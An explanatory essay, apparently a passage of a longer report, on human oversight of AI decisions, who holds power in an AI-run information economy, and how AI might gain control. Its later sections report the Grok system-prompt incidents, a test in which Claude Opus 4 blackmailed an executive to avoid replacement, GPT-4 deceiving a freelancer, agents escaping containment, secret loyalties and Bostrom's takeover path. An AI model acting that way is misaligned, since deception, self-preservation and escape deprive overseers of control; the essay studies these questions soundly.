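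Payment and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42.3 per cent, though people still followed it more often than not. People also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so it can't show which helped more.

The time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often. With the limit, they followed correct advice less often, perhaps because some ran out of time, but the difference between the two changes could be due to chance. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice.

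Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender" and treat AI as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues that this theory faces significant challenges and defends a rival, "System 0", in which AI influences the material people think about before they start thinking. System 0 describes the housing official's situation better than the puzzles do. Anyone who doubted the chatbot could find its mistake by redoing the sum, because the puzzle contained all the necessary facts. The official can't find a mistake by rechecking the case if the software has left out the doctor's letter.

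People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants rejected correct advice only 7.3 per cent of the time, but other studies have found more resistance. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecast, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists received predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. Their diagnoses did not improve on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

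Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would reduce one error and increase the other. Feedback can reduce both, but the housing official gets very little of it. If she wrongly refuses a grant and the applicant doesn't appeal, the file looks the same as one for a correct refusal.

### Asking Claude what to say

In private life, people hand over decisions without any pressure from a manager. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, Claude's developer, at the time. The study treats a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, moves her judgements away from her values, or leads her to act against those values.

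The researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm, on a scale from none to severe. Severe cases included Claude confirming a delusion and users relying on it for decisions in many parts of their lives. Anthropic's summary puts the rate of severe potential at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

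These rates vary widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked Claude for every message they sent to a romantic interest, and it supplied the exact words and emojis and told them when to send each one. Some people who had sent such a message regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Like the official's letters, these messages went out under the name of someone who had not written them.

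These users asked Claude what to do without being pushed into it, and they usually accepted the answer. They also liked the result, at least at first. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than others. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's words or judgements. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversations highly.

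A company that trained a model directly on such ratings would therefore reward some of the conversations users later regret. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind companies use in training. It was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, its scores neither rewarded nor penalised such answers much.

The rates are approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale had only four levels, so a "severe" rating from one and a "moderate" rating from the other counted as agreement. The study also assessed each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who asked for help with one decision a day for a year. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated,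 but the researchers can't say whether Claude, its users or their willingness to leave ratings had changed.

The definition also leaves out most kinds of dependence. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who has satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. By the same reasoning, the drivers who had forgotten how to read a map would count as disempowered only once the app took them somewhere they did not want to go. The low rates are good news about advice in individual conversations, but they don't measure whether people could still manage without AI. That ability matters more for gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

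### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, did great harm with simple arithmetic and no advanced AI. The government wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but tax records often gave only a yearly total. The software divided that total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

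A woman might have earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software averaged her total of A$20,800 over the whole year and recorded an income of A$800 for every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. Unless she could produce evidence such as payslips, sometimes from years before, the government sent her a bill.

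Officials in the Department of Human Services designed the scheme. Their staff had previously used averages at times, but also investigated discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking employers for records. The new system left that work to the person who received the letter. The number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Several people could have stopped it. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be unlawful. The minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing in early 2015 that said the law might have to change, but the proposal that went to the Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. A royal commission found in 2023 that Morrison had allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask about the contradiction. Morrison, who had since been prime minister, rejected the finding.

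Niu argues that the automated system shielded the Cabinet from the suffering it caused, and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. The second point is plausible, because no ordinary staff could have investigated 20,000 people a week. But the Cabinet approved the scheme without the legal warning because people had left it out. Much as the Ming emperors did, ministers signed a decision that other people had largely settled when they wrote the draft.

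Australia's Robodebt scheme took years to overturn. From 2017, members of a tribunal that hears welfare appeals cancelled debts in individual cases. Their rulings were not public, and the department neither appealed against them nor applied them to anyone else. In 2019 Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. That November the government stopped using averaged income alone to calculate debts and, days later, conceded that Amato's debt had no lawful basis. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

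The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved an algorithm that looked for patterns of risk and used nationality as one of them. Officials could in theory review each file, but according to Niu, families flagged by the system could hardly ever overcome the presumption of fraud. The system was much simpler than a language model.

### What makes a review more than a signature

The housing official needs enough time to disagree. Her managers could give her fewer files, or let her skim most of them and read a random few in full. Niu proposes compulsory delays for high-stakes decisions, during which the official would have to examine the evidence or write down her reasons. A delay alone would achieve little, since she could simply wait it out.

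She also needs information that the software has not selected for her. Niu suggests that the system list the documents it found but left out, with a reason for each. This list would show her that there was a doctor's letter if the search had found it. To catch what the search missed, she would have to open the original file or call the applicant.

Access to the facts is not enough if the person signing has no reason to check them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case that Niu discusses, a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. He could have looked them up. The opposing lawyers did, because they wanted his argument to fail, and they couldn't find the cases. To create similar opposition in office work, Niu proposes pairing each important draft with a written case against it and requiring someone to record which was right.

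Finally, she must be able to refuse without damaging her career, and her refusal must have an effect. The government lawyers who warned about Robodebt knew the law and had time to study the proposal, but could not stop it. Tribunal members could cancel one person's debt, but not the rule that had produced it. The EU's directive on platform work protects people who overrule an app company's software, but it does not cover a city's housing office.

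Counting how often an official overrules the software won't show whether these conditions hold. She may always agree with it because it is always right or because she has stopped reading. Airports deal with a similar problem by occasionally showing baggage screeners images of fake weapons. The city could likewise slip drafts with known mistakes into her 80 files and correct them before any letter went out. If she caught only one in five, like the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments who received neither payment nor feedback, her signature would protect very few applicants from the software's mistakes.

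## Who holds power in an economy run on information?

If the housing official's signature protects very few applicants, somebody or something else is deciding who gets a grant. It could be the city, the company that wrote the software, or the software itself. It helps to ask who can change what the system does, who can switch it off, and who gains from it. In the housing office, the company can change how the software picks out pages. The city can cancel the contract, but it could hardly do so on a morning when 80 files are waiting. The city saves on salaries and the company collects a fee.

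The question about gain is the weakest of these, because people can profit from things they have no power over. A café owner may do well when a railway station opens next door, but she didn't decide where to build it. Still, people who gain from an arrangement usually try to keep it, so it helps to know who they are.

Writers on the information economy have variously said that power in it belongs to owners, experts, states, users or, most recently, AI systems.

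### The owners

Shoshana Zuboff makes the best-known case that the owners hold power in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Google at first used its records of people's searches to improve its search engine, then found that they also helped to predict which adverts people would click on. It made its fortune from advertisers who wanted those clicks. Zuboff thinks such companies move from watching people to steering them, because the surest way to predict what people will do is to get them to do it. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game that sent players into the streets to look for imaginary creatures. Businesses paid to have the game bring players to their doors.

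Zuboff calls the whole network of devices "Big Other". Krupiy (2024), in *How the Electric Toothbrush, Search Engine, Smartphone, Social Media and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a passage that describes this network as a "connected puppet" and surveillance capitalism as the "puppet master". So Zuboff thinks an economic system rules, rather than the machines, and nobody can ask an economic system to change how the devices work.

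Krupiy criticizes Zuboff for not showing in detail why her claim should hold for every digital technology. She shares Zuboff's worry, and extends it even to electric toothbrushes that use AI, but she thinks corporate and state power have become too entangled to separate. Stephanie Sherman, whom Krupiy discusses, is more hopeful, arguing that a city's cameras and sensors can serve goals such as privacy, depending on how people design them and who owns the data.

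The writer Cory Doctorow made a more damaging objection in 2020. He thinks Zuboff believes too much of what advertising companies claim about their influence over people, and that their real power comes from monopoly. A company has less need to change customers' minds if they have nowhere else to go. The modest effects in the experiments on feeds suggest he is at least partly right.

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that someone who sells kettles on Amazon isn't really in a market. Amazon decides who sees her kettle and takes a cut of each sale, much as a feudal lord took part of a tenant's harvest. Her customers also do unpaid work for Amazon, he argues, because their clicks train its ranking system. His best evidence is that sellers keep paying Amazon's fees because so many of their customers shop there. The critic Evgeny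 Morozov objects to all talk of digital feudalism, because technology companies invest heavily and compete with one another, as capitalists always have. It makes little difference to the seller who is right, because Amazon can still change its ranking or remove her from the shop.

The historian Jill Lepore gives the newest version of this answer in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). According to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*, she argues that a handful of billionaires steer a system that only appears to run itself, although in Texas Public Radio's interview *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026) she describes the artificial state as "government by machine instead of government by consent".

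Lepore doesn't think anyone planned this at the start. Szalai explains in *Rule by automation* that it grew out of a sensible wish to make government more efficient, first by counting people in a census and later by giving them identification numbers. Lepore's own example is the opinion poll. George Gallup's staff knocked on doors, then pollsters switched to the telephone because it was quicker, and neither step did any harm. She told the journalist Chris Hedges that things changed in this century, when a few men who run huge corporations set out to replace the public sphere with platforms they control.

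Much of her evidence comes from what these men say. Mint's *What AI has in common with dogs*, a review of the book, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying it would be "awesome" to replace presidents with an AI that could talk to everyone on Earth and work out what they want. Dubarle imagined a similar machine in 1948. Lepore also traces the idea to the technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted scientists and engineers to replace politicians, and numbers to replace people's names. Elon Musk's grandfather was the movement's national chairman in Canada.

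This is better evidence of ambition than of power, and a grandfather's politics are weak evidence of his grandson's. Lepore also cites studies that link social media to the decline of democracy around the world. Those studies cover longer periods than the experiments on feeds, but over ten years a country also has recessions, wars and elections, so it is hard to tell what caused the decline.

Szalai finds Lepore sentimental about the democracy that the artificial state is replacing. Mint's more basic objection is that she overestimates the influence of individual billionaires. It argues that AI's effects on society will depend no more on Musk's political views than the car's effects depended on Henry Ford's. But Ford could not alter every car on the road overnight, whereas Musk's company made roughly that kind of change to its chatbot more than once in 2025.

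### Sixteen hours in July

Grok is a language model made by Musk's company xAI. People on X can ask it questions in public by tagging it in a post. Its answers depend partly on its training and partly on a system prompt, a page or so of instructions that the company gives the model before each conversation. Retraining a large model takes a lot of time and computing power, but anyone with access to the prompt can edit it in a minute.

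In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's earnings. The company said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. It reversed the change and promised to publish its prompts.

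Musk announced a significant improvement to Grok in early July. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes a new line in the public prompt that instructed the model to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Before this update, Grok had criticised the myth that Jews control Hollywood. Afterwards it told a user that Jewish executives dominated the major studios and linked this to the "subversive" themes the user had asked about. MS NOW cautions that a chatbot's answers to the same question vary, and that xAI may have made other, unpublished changes.

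Late on 7 July, another update went live, and over the next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the update had restored old instructions by mistake. Staff ran experiments in which they removed parts of the system to find which instructions did the harm, and they blamed three lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok joined in when a thread already contained hate speech. The company disabled the bot after 16 hours, removed the old code and published the new prompt.

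xAI changed what Grok did, switched it off and changed it back, all within days. If the company's account is true, nobody there had chosen the praise of Hitler, so this was an outcome that people at the company did not want. But they could stop it, and they did, so Grok did not have control.

The owner's control was clumsy, though. Engineers could change the instructions in a minute, but they could not foresee the result and needed experiments to learn which sentences had caused it. It is also unclear who "the owner" was. xAI said that in May one person changed what Grok told people across the platform without permission. Musk's part is harder to establish. Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, a Greek summary of reports by TechCrunch and The Verge, quotes a former employee who said in February 2026 that Musk was actively trying to make the model less restrained because he regards safety as a kind of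 censorship. The source is anonymous and had left the company, so this may be unfair to Musk. Even so, the record for 2025 fits Lepore's view better than the comparison with Ford.

Outsiders have found it much harder to switch anything off. Civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centre in Memphis, which they say pollute nearby neighbourhoods and lack the necessary permits. According to Bode and Masnick, who write for the website Techdirt, the US Justice Department asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened national security by seeking to "shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations. The department protected the software because the armed forces had started to use it, not because of anything the software did.

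### The experts

Someone has to understand these systems, and the people who do might gain power. The sociologist Daniel Bell made the classic argument for this in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). He thought that power in an industrial society came from owning factories, and that theoretical knowledge would be the main resource in the society replacing it. Theoretical knowledge is organised knowledge, such as physics or economics, that can guide invention and policy. His evidence was that white-collar workers in the United States had outnumbered manual workers since 1956, and that scientists and engineers were among the fastest-growing occupational groups.

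Bell thought politicians, rather than experts, would still make the final decisions, because people disagree about what they value and no technique can settle that. Critics such as the sociologist Krishan Kumar replied that even this view gave knowledge too much importance, because much white-collar work was routine and most experts worked for the same corporations and governments as before.

xAI's engineers show how little an expert's knowledge may be worth against an employer. They could edit the prompt, but their managers could reverse the edit and dismiss them. At least 11 engineers and two founders announced their departure in the week after the news in February 2026 that Musk's rocket company SpaceX was buying xAI, as Liberal.gr reports. Some of them left to start new businesses. Others may have disliked the company's direction, but leaving doesn't change what Grok does.

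Experts have more power when many of them threaten to leave at once. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. This power depends on being hard to replace, so it will shrink if AI systems learn to do the experts' work.

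### States, and the sale of TikTok

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that states have learned to use networks that private companies built. They point out that networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because people want to connect where others already have. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut somebody off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

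Their best example is SWIFT, a Belgian organisation that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under European law and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very difficult for Iran to get paid for its oil. The main objection is that using such a chokepoint weakens it, because other countries build alternatives. Russia and China have both built their own payment-messaging systems, though neither has come close to replacing SWIFT.

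Two states have used such powers over TikTok's ranking system. The app's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, and about 170 million Americans used the app. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's US business. The law also barred any later co-operation with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok stopped working in the United States the following night and came back within a day, after Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the ban. He then postponed the ban several times.

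China could also stop ByteDance from selling the algorithm, because in 2020 it had added personalised recommendation technology to its list of exports that need a licence. In September 2025, a Chinese official said the two countries had agreed that ByteDance would license the algorithm instead. Trump approved the plan in an executive order on 25 September, and the transfer to a new joint venture took place on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the law's limit of 20, and other investors took the rest. The joint venture is to retrain the recommendation system on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's data centres.

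| | Can it change what Americans see? | Can it stop the US service? | What does it gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint venture | Yes, by retraining the system | Yes | Income from the app, and influence over the feed |
| ByteDance | Not directly, though it supplied the original algorithm | Only if the licence lets it withdraw the algorithm | A 19.9 per cent share, and the advertising and shopping business |
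| US government | Not openly, but it approved the new owners | Yes, as it showed in January 2025 | Less Chinese influence |
| Chinese government | No longer through ByteDance's control of the feed | It could have blocked the transfer | A say in the terms of the deal |
| Recommendation system | No | No | Nothing |

The law's ban on co-operation over the algorithm is hard to reconcile with a licence from ByteDance, and outsiders can't judge how independent the joint venture is without seeing the terms. It is clearer that the recommendation system, the main asset both governments were bargaining over, played no part in deciding the outcome. Even after retraining it, the new owners may not know what it favours. The experiment on X's feed found a political tilt that may not have been deliberate.

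### The users

Yochai Benkler, a law professor, once had good reason to think that power would move to users. In *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), he argued that from the nineteenth century, reaching a large audience took an expensive printing press or transmitter, so whoever could afford one decided what to produce, and everyone else read, listened or watched. Cheap computers and the internet changed that by giving millions of people the equipment to make and share things, which they often did without pay. Benkler expected a new folk culture, whose members would be more critical of what they read because they also wrote.

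His best evidence was that volunteers had already written much of Linux, an operating system, and made Wikipedia into a useful encyclopaedia. Users of these projects do especially well on the first question, because anyone can correct an article, and anyone who dislikes a project's direction can copy the whole thing and start another.

Benkler warned in 2006 that the old media companies would fight back and that the outcome was uncertain. The political scientist Matthew Hindman found in 2008 that a few political websites got most of the links and readers, so most people were free to publish but reached a very small audience. New companies eventually did more than the old ones to limit users' power. Benkler wrote in 2016 that smartphones, app stores and cloud computing had concentrated power again.

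Language models have made the equipment expensive again, since training a leading one costs far more than a printing press. Some companies publish their trained models, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter them, and the maker can't switch them off. But users still rely on a company to pay for the next model and to choose to give it away. Volunteers' work has also helped the owners, because companies train language models on free encyclopaedias and free software.

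### AI systems as a fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems now count as power holders alongside people, the state and enterprises. They compare these systems to companies, and do not claim that the systems are conscious or should count as persons in law. A company has no mind, but other people have to negotiate with it, regulate it and put up with its decisions, so the law came to treat it as an actor.

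They call something an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around what it does, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. A bank's fraud detection system qualifies. If it flags a customer's payment, the bank freezes her account, and she has to deal with the consequences as though an official had ruled against her. Other examples are hiring software that rejects applicants and navigation apps that redirect traffic. Markets don't qualify, because they have no clear boundary and nobody can point to a decision a market made.

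A traffic light seems to meet this criterion too. Drivers plan around it, treat red as an order and can't easily override it, yet nobody thinks traffic lights share power with the state. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that a traffic light lacks other qualities they look for. The systems they describe combine information from huge numbers of people, contain built-in judgements about what matters, are partly opaque even to their designers, and are hard to remove once an organisation has arranged its work around them.

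Opacity and being hard to remove matter because they could leave an owner unable to change a system or switch it off. But the criterion measures only how other people have to treat the system, which is the same whether or not the owner controls it. A customer with a frozen account has to treat the bank's fraud detector as an authority, even though a manager at the bank can raise its threshold. Grok and TikTok's feed could both pass as actors to their users, yet in both cases people changed the system or its ownership.

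Calling such a system an actor may also help its owner avoid responsibility. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars warned in 2017 that companies could use legal personhood for AI to escape liability. *The Digital Gorilla* doesn't call for personhood, but a bank could still use a theory like this to claim that its fraud detector froze an account and the bank only responded.

### If a few people used AI to take over

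The evidence so far suggests that owners hold the power, though states can overrule them when they care enough. This is still cause for concern. In the 1950s, Wiener feared that a small group would use machines to control everyone else, and better machines make that easier.

Rulers have always needed other people, such as soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and clerks, to carry out their orders. If enough of them refuse, a dictator falls. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but some units would not move against the parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days. If machines could do the work of soldiers and clerks, refusing to do it would no longer protect anyone.

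In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade far better than anyone trying to stop them.

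Nobody has done any of this. The first route would need military robots much better and more numerous than today's, and the third would need a long lead over rival companies and states. A secret loyalty looks less far-fetched since May 2025, when, by xAI's account, one unauthorised edit changed what Grok said across a whole platform. People noticed because Grok brought up South Africa in a conversation about baseball. A loyalty that had no effect until the day of the coup would be much harder to notice.

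In such a takeover, the leader could change the systems or switch them off, and he would gain from them. If an AI held power itself, nobody could change it or switch it off, and whatever it gained would serve ends that no person had set. The difference matters because a remedy for one danger can increase the other. A system that obeys its owner perfectly will never take power for itself, but it would also obey an order to help him stage a coup. Training a system to refuse unlawful orders would make it less useful for a coup, but it would then sometimes overrule its owner, who would have to rely on its judgment. Requiring several people to approve any change to a system, and keeping records that outsiders can inspect, should help against both dangers.

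One danger could also lead to the other. A ruler who had replaced his soldiers and clerks with machines would have nobody to turn to if the machines stopped obeying, and he might depend on those same machines to find out that they had stopped.

### How anyone could tell that power had moved

Shocking or unexplained behaviour doesn't show that an AI holds power. Grok's behaviour was both on the day it called itself "MechaHitler", but its owner put a stop to it. The owner's word isn't reliable evidence either, because a company in trouble has an obvious reason to blame its software, and a company looking for investors has a reason to exaggerate what its software can do.

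A failed attempt by an owner to change a system would be better evidence. Engineers might remove a behaviour and find that it returned after the next round of training, which the system had helped to prepare. Or the system might behave as they wanted during tests and revert afterwards. One such failure could be bad engineering, but a series of failures that all protected the same aim would be harder to explain that way.

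A failed attempt to switch a system off would be more serious still, but the reason for the failure matters. If the city cannot turn off its software because nobody remembers how to assess a grant, it has lost control through dependence and could recover by training staff. Training won't help if the software has copied itself to computers the city doesn't know about. Hedges describes the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, when more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them, as a case of AI developing its own goals. OpenAI had not chosen the attack, so the case met part of the test of control, but the company found the agents and contained them.

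Control of money would also leave evidence. At present the profits from AI systems go to shareholders, who can spend them as they like. It would be worrying if investigators found an AI agent paying for accounts or rented computers that no person knew about, especially if the agent used them to keep itself running.

A bank or ministry could test some of this before anything goes wrong, much as hospitals practise for power cuts. It could turn off an important AI system for a day without warning the staff who depend on it. Outside inspectors would record how long the system took to stop, whether it had stopped everywhere, and how much of the work people could still do by hand.

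## By what steps could an advanced AI turn influence into control?

So far, owners and governments have usually managed to change or switch off an AI system when they cared enough to try. People who expect this to end give two different explanations. In one, an AI system with aims of its own gains control by talking, paying and hiring. In the other, people lose control because companies and governments gradually stop needing them, even though no AI system seeks control.

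### An AI with aims of its own

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, gave the best-known account of an AI takeover in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A version of the argument that relies on influence alone goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI systems will have aims that their developers did not intend and cannot correct.
2. Money, allies and access to computers help with almost any aim, so such a system will try to get them.
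3. It will succeed, because it is better than people at persuading, earning and planning, and because people have already handed it a lot of work.
4. Its gains will leave people with less say over what happens.
5. People will not be able to take that say back.

A system has an aim in this sense if it chooses actions by how well they bring about some result, whether or not it feels anything.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, lists six abilities he thought an advanced AI could use: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. Early in his story, an AI on a computer with no internet connection uses social manipulation to persuade its keepers to connect it. It then earns money and buys help while pretending to be harmless. It acts openly only when nobody can stop it, and it may then use force.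 An AI that used only influence would have to gain lasting power without that last stage.

Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. AI systems have out-argued champion debaters, but changing a paid volunteer's mind in a short chat falls far short of that standard.

There is some evidence for the smaller steps. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight to get a freelancer to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. The testers had suggested hiring someone and carried out many of the steps themselves. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and said it had not seen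 such behaviour in real use. Neither test shows that a system would pursue one hidden aim for years, as Bostrom's story requires.

### Would its gain be our loss?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales assumes that AI systems will seek power and get it, and asks whether people would then lose power. He finds that the simple argument that they would uses "power" in two senses. The first is power to do things, which a system gains from money and technology. A researcher who cures cancer gains this kind of power without taking it from anyone, and her patients gain some too. The second is power over other people, which leaves those people worse off when someone holds it illegitimately.

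An AI might still seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. It might also take land, energy or money that they need. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. People suffer domination if the AI has illegitimate power over them, incapacitation if they can no longer build good lives, and disenfranchisement if they no longer influence where civilisation goes.

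How much they lose depends on the system's goal. Controlling a government would not help a trading system that only has to advise, within a minute, whether to buy a certain share. But if the system's goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, more resources are always useful and it has a reason to remove even small obstacles. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have such broad goals.

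Suppose the trading system gets rich, employs 10,000 people on good wages and pays for most of the research that members of parliament read. Its employees can build good lives, so they are not incapacitated. Whether it dominates them is debatable. Bales compares the system to a basketball coach, who has power over the players with their consent and for their good. He thinks the system would still dominate its employees if it used its power for its own ends, even if they benefited. But if parliament in practice does whatever the system's research recommends, the whole country, including people who have never worked for the system, has lost influence over its future.

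Bales raises two difficulties for this story. A weak system could not control people, while a very strong one might not need their labour or fear their anger. A takeover that depends on hiring and managing people therefore needs a system between the two, in what he calls the "Goldilocks zone", and such a system may never exist. A system strong enough to ignore people could still harm them by taking what they need.

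The other difficulty is that the argument is simplest if force works better than trade. If the AI gets what it wants by paying people, the argument needs a further step showing how trade turns into control. That isn't absurd, since critics say rich countries already use trade and lending to control poorer ones. Bales considers the existing case for a radical loss of human power speculative, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power without limit.

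### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do without an AI that seeks power. Their argument can also be put as a list:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more kinds of work.
2. Companies and governments that rely on it outcompete the others, which must copy them or fail.
3. Institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight.
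4. As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them, even if they can still vote and shop.
5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another until people cannot reverse them.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, discussed it in an interview recorded in August 2025. According to the interview's summary, people could lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

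Customers influence companies because they have money. Suppose an electricity company sells mainly to the households of one town, so it has to charge prices they can afford. If a data centre starts buying 90 per cent of its power, the company will plan its cables and prices around the data centre instead. If AI has also replaced many of the town's workers, households will have less money to spend on the remaining power. They can still choose their supplier, but their choice affects only a tenth of the company's sales.

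A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, and uses machines as clerks and soldiers, has less to fear from a strike. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' labour. The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens receive generous benefits but have little say in government. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so an established democracy can evidently survive large oil revenues, though Norway has always needed its citizens to work and pay taxes.

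BlueDot Impact's *gradual disempowerment summary* describes a hypothetical country that still holds elections, but whose AI bureaucracy has become too complicated for any government to really change.

Culture could change in a similar way. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes three ways AI could replace people in culture. AI systems could produce most of the stories, songs and images, determine which of these spread, and become the companions and debating partners with whom people work out what they believe. Ranking systems already determine much of what spreads, although people can still look for things themselves.

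People could lose influence before any AI works alone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of a person and an AI assistant. If the assistants pull the work away from their users' values, but the teams win because they are faster, a growing share of what society produces will reflect values that the people credited with it do not hold. The researchers' figures for Claude suggest that severe distortion of this kind is rare so far.

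The strongest evidence is for the claim that AI can do more of people's work, and competition has long pushed firms to adopt machines that save money. The historical evidence is mixed on whether institutions neglect people they do not need, as the oil states show. The claim that people would lose influence permanently is extrapolation, because no society has yet automated enough to test it.

It is also extrapolation to assume that AI will keep improving until people have nothing left to offer. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts share this assumption, whether they focus on people slowly losing power or on AI steadily advancing far beyond human abilities. Progress might stop by itself, or people might stop it, as when OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in 2026. If AI came to do nine-tenths of the work in a power station and got no further, the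 electricians who did the rest would have a great deal of influence over the station's owner.

### Harari's argument from words

Harari's argument overlaps with both versions. In *Nexus* (2024) he writes that power "always stems from cooperation between large numbers of humans". Strangers cooperate because they accept the same laws, money and religious stories. Until recently only people could produce these, because only people could use language.

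Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes a talk in Davos on 22 January 2026, in which Harari concluded that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI". He expects this to include religion and the courts, since laws are made of words. If a religion gives authority to whoever knows its holy books best, he argues, that expert will soon be an AI.

An AI might take over the writing of most contracts without gaining power, just as a solicitor's clerk who drafts the contract for a house sale gains no claim to the house. To have power, it would also need a say in what the contracts require, or the right to enter contracts on its own behalf.

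Harari therefore asked the leaders in Davos whether they would recognise AI systems as legal persons, which can own property and sue. Companies are already legal persons, but people make decisions for them. Harari thinks an AI will soon be able to run a company with no human executives or shareholders. If the United States allowed this, other countries would have to admit such companies or cut themselves off from American finance. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against AI personhood, so governments can refuse it, though a state law doesn't bind other countries.

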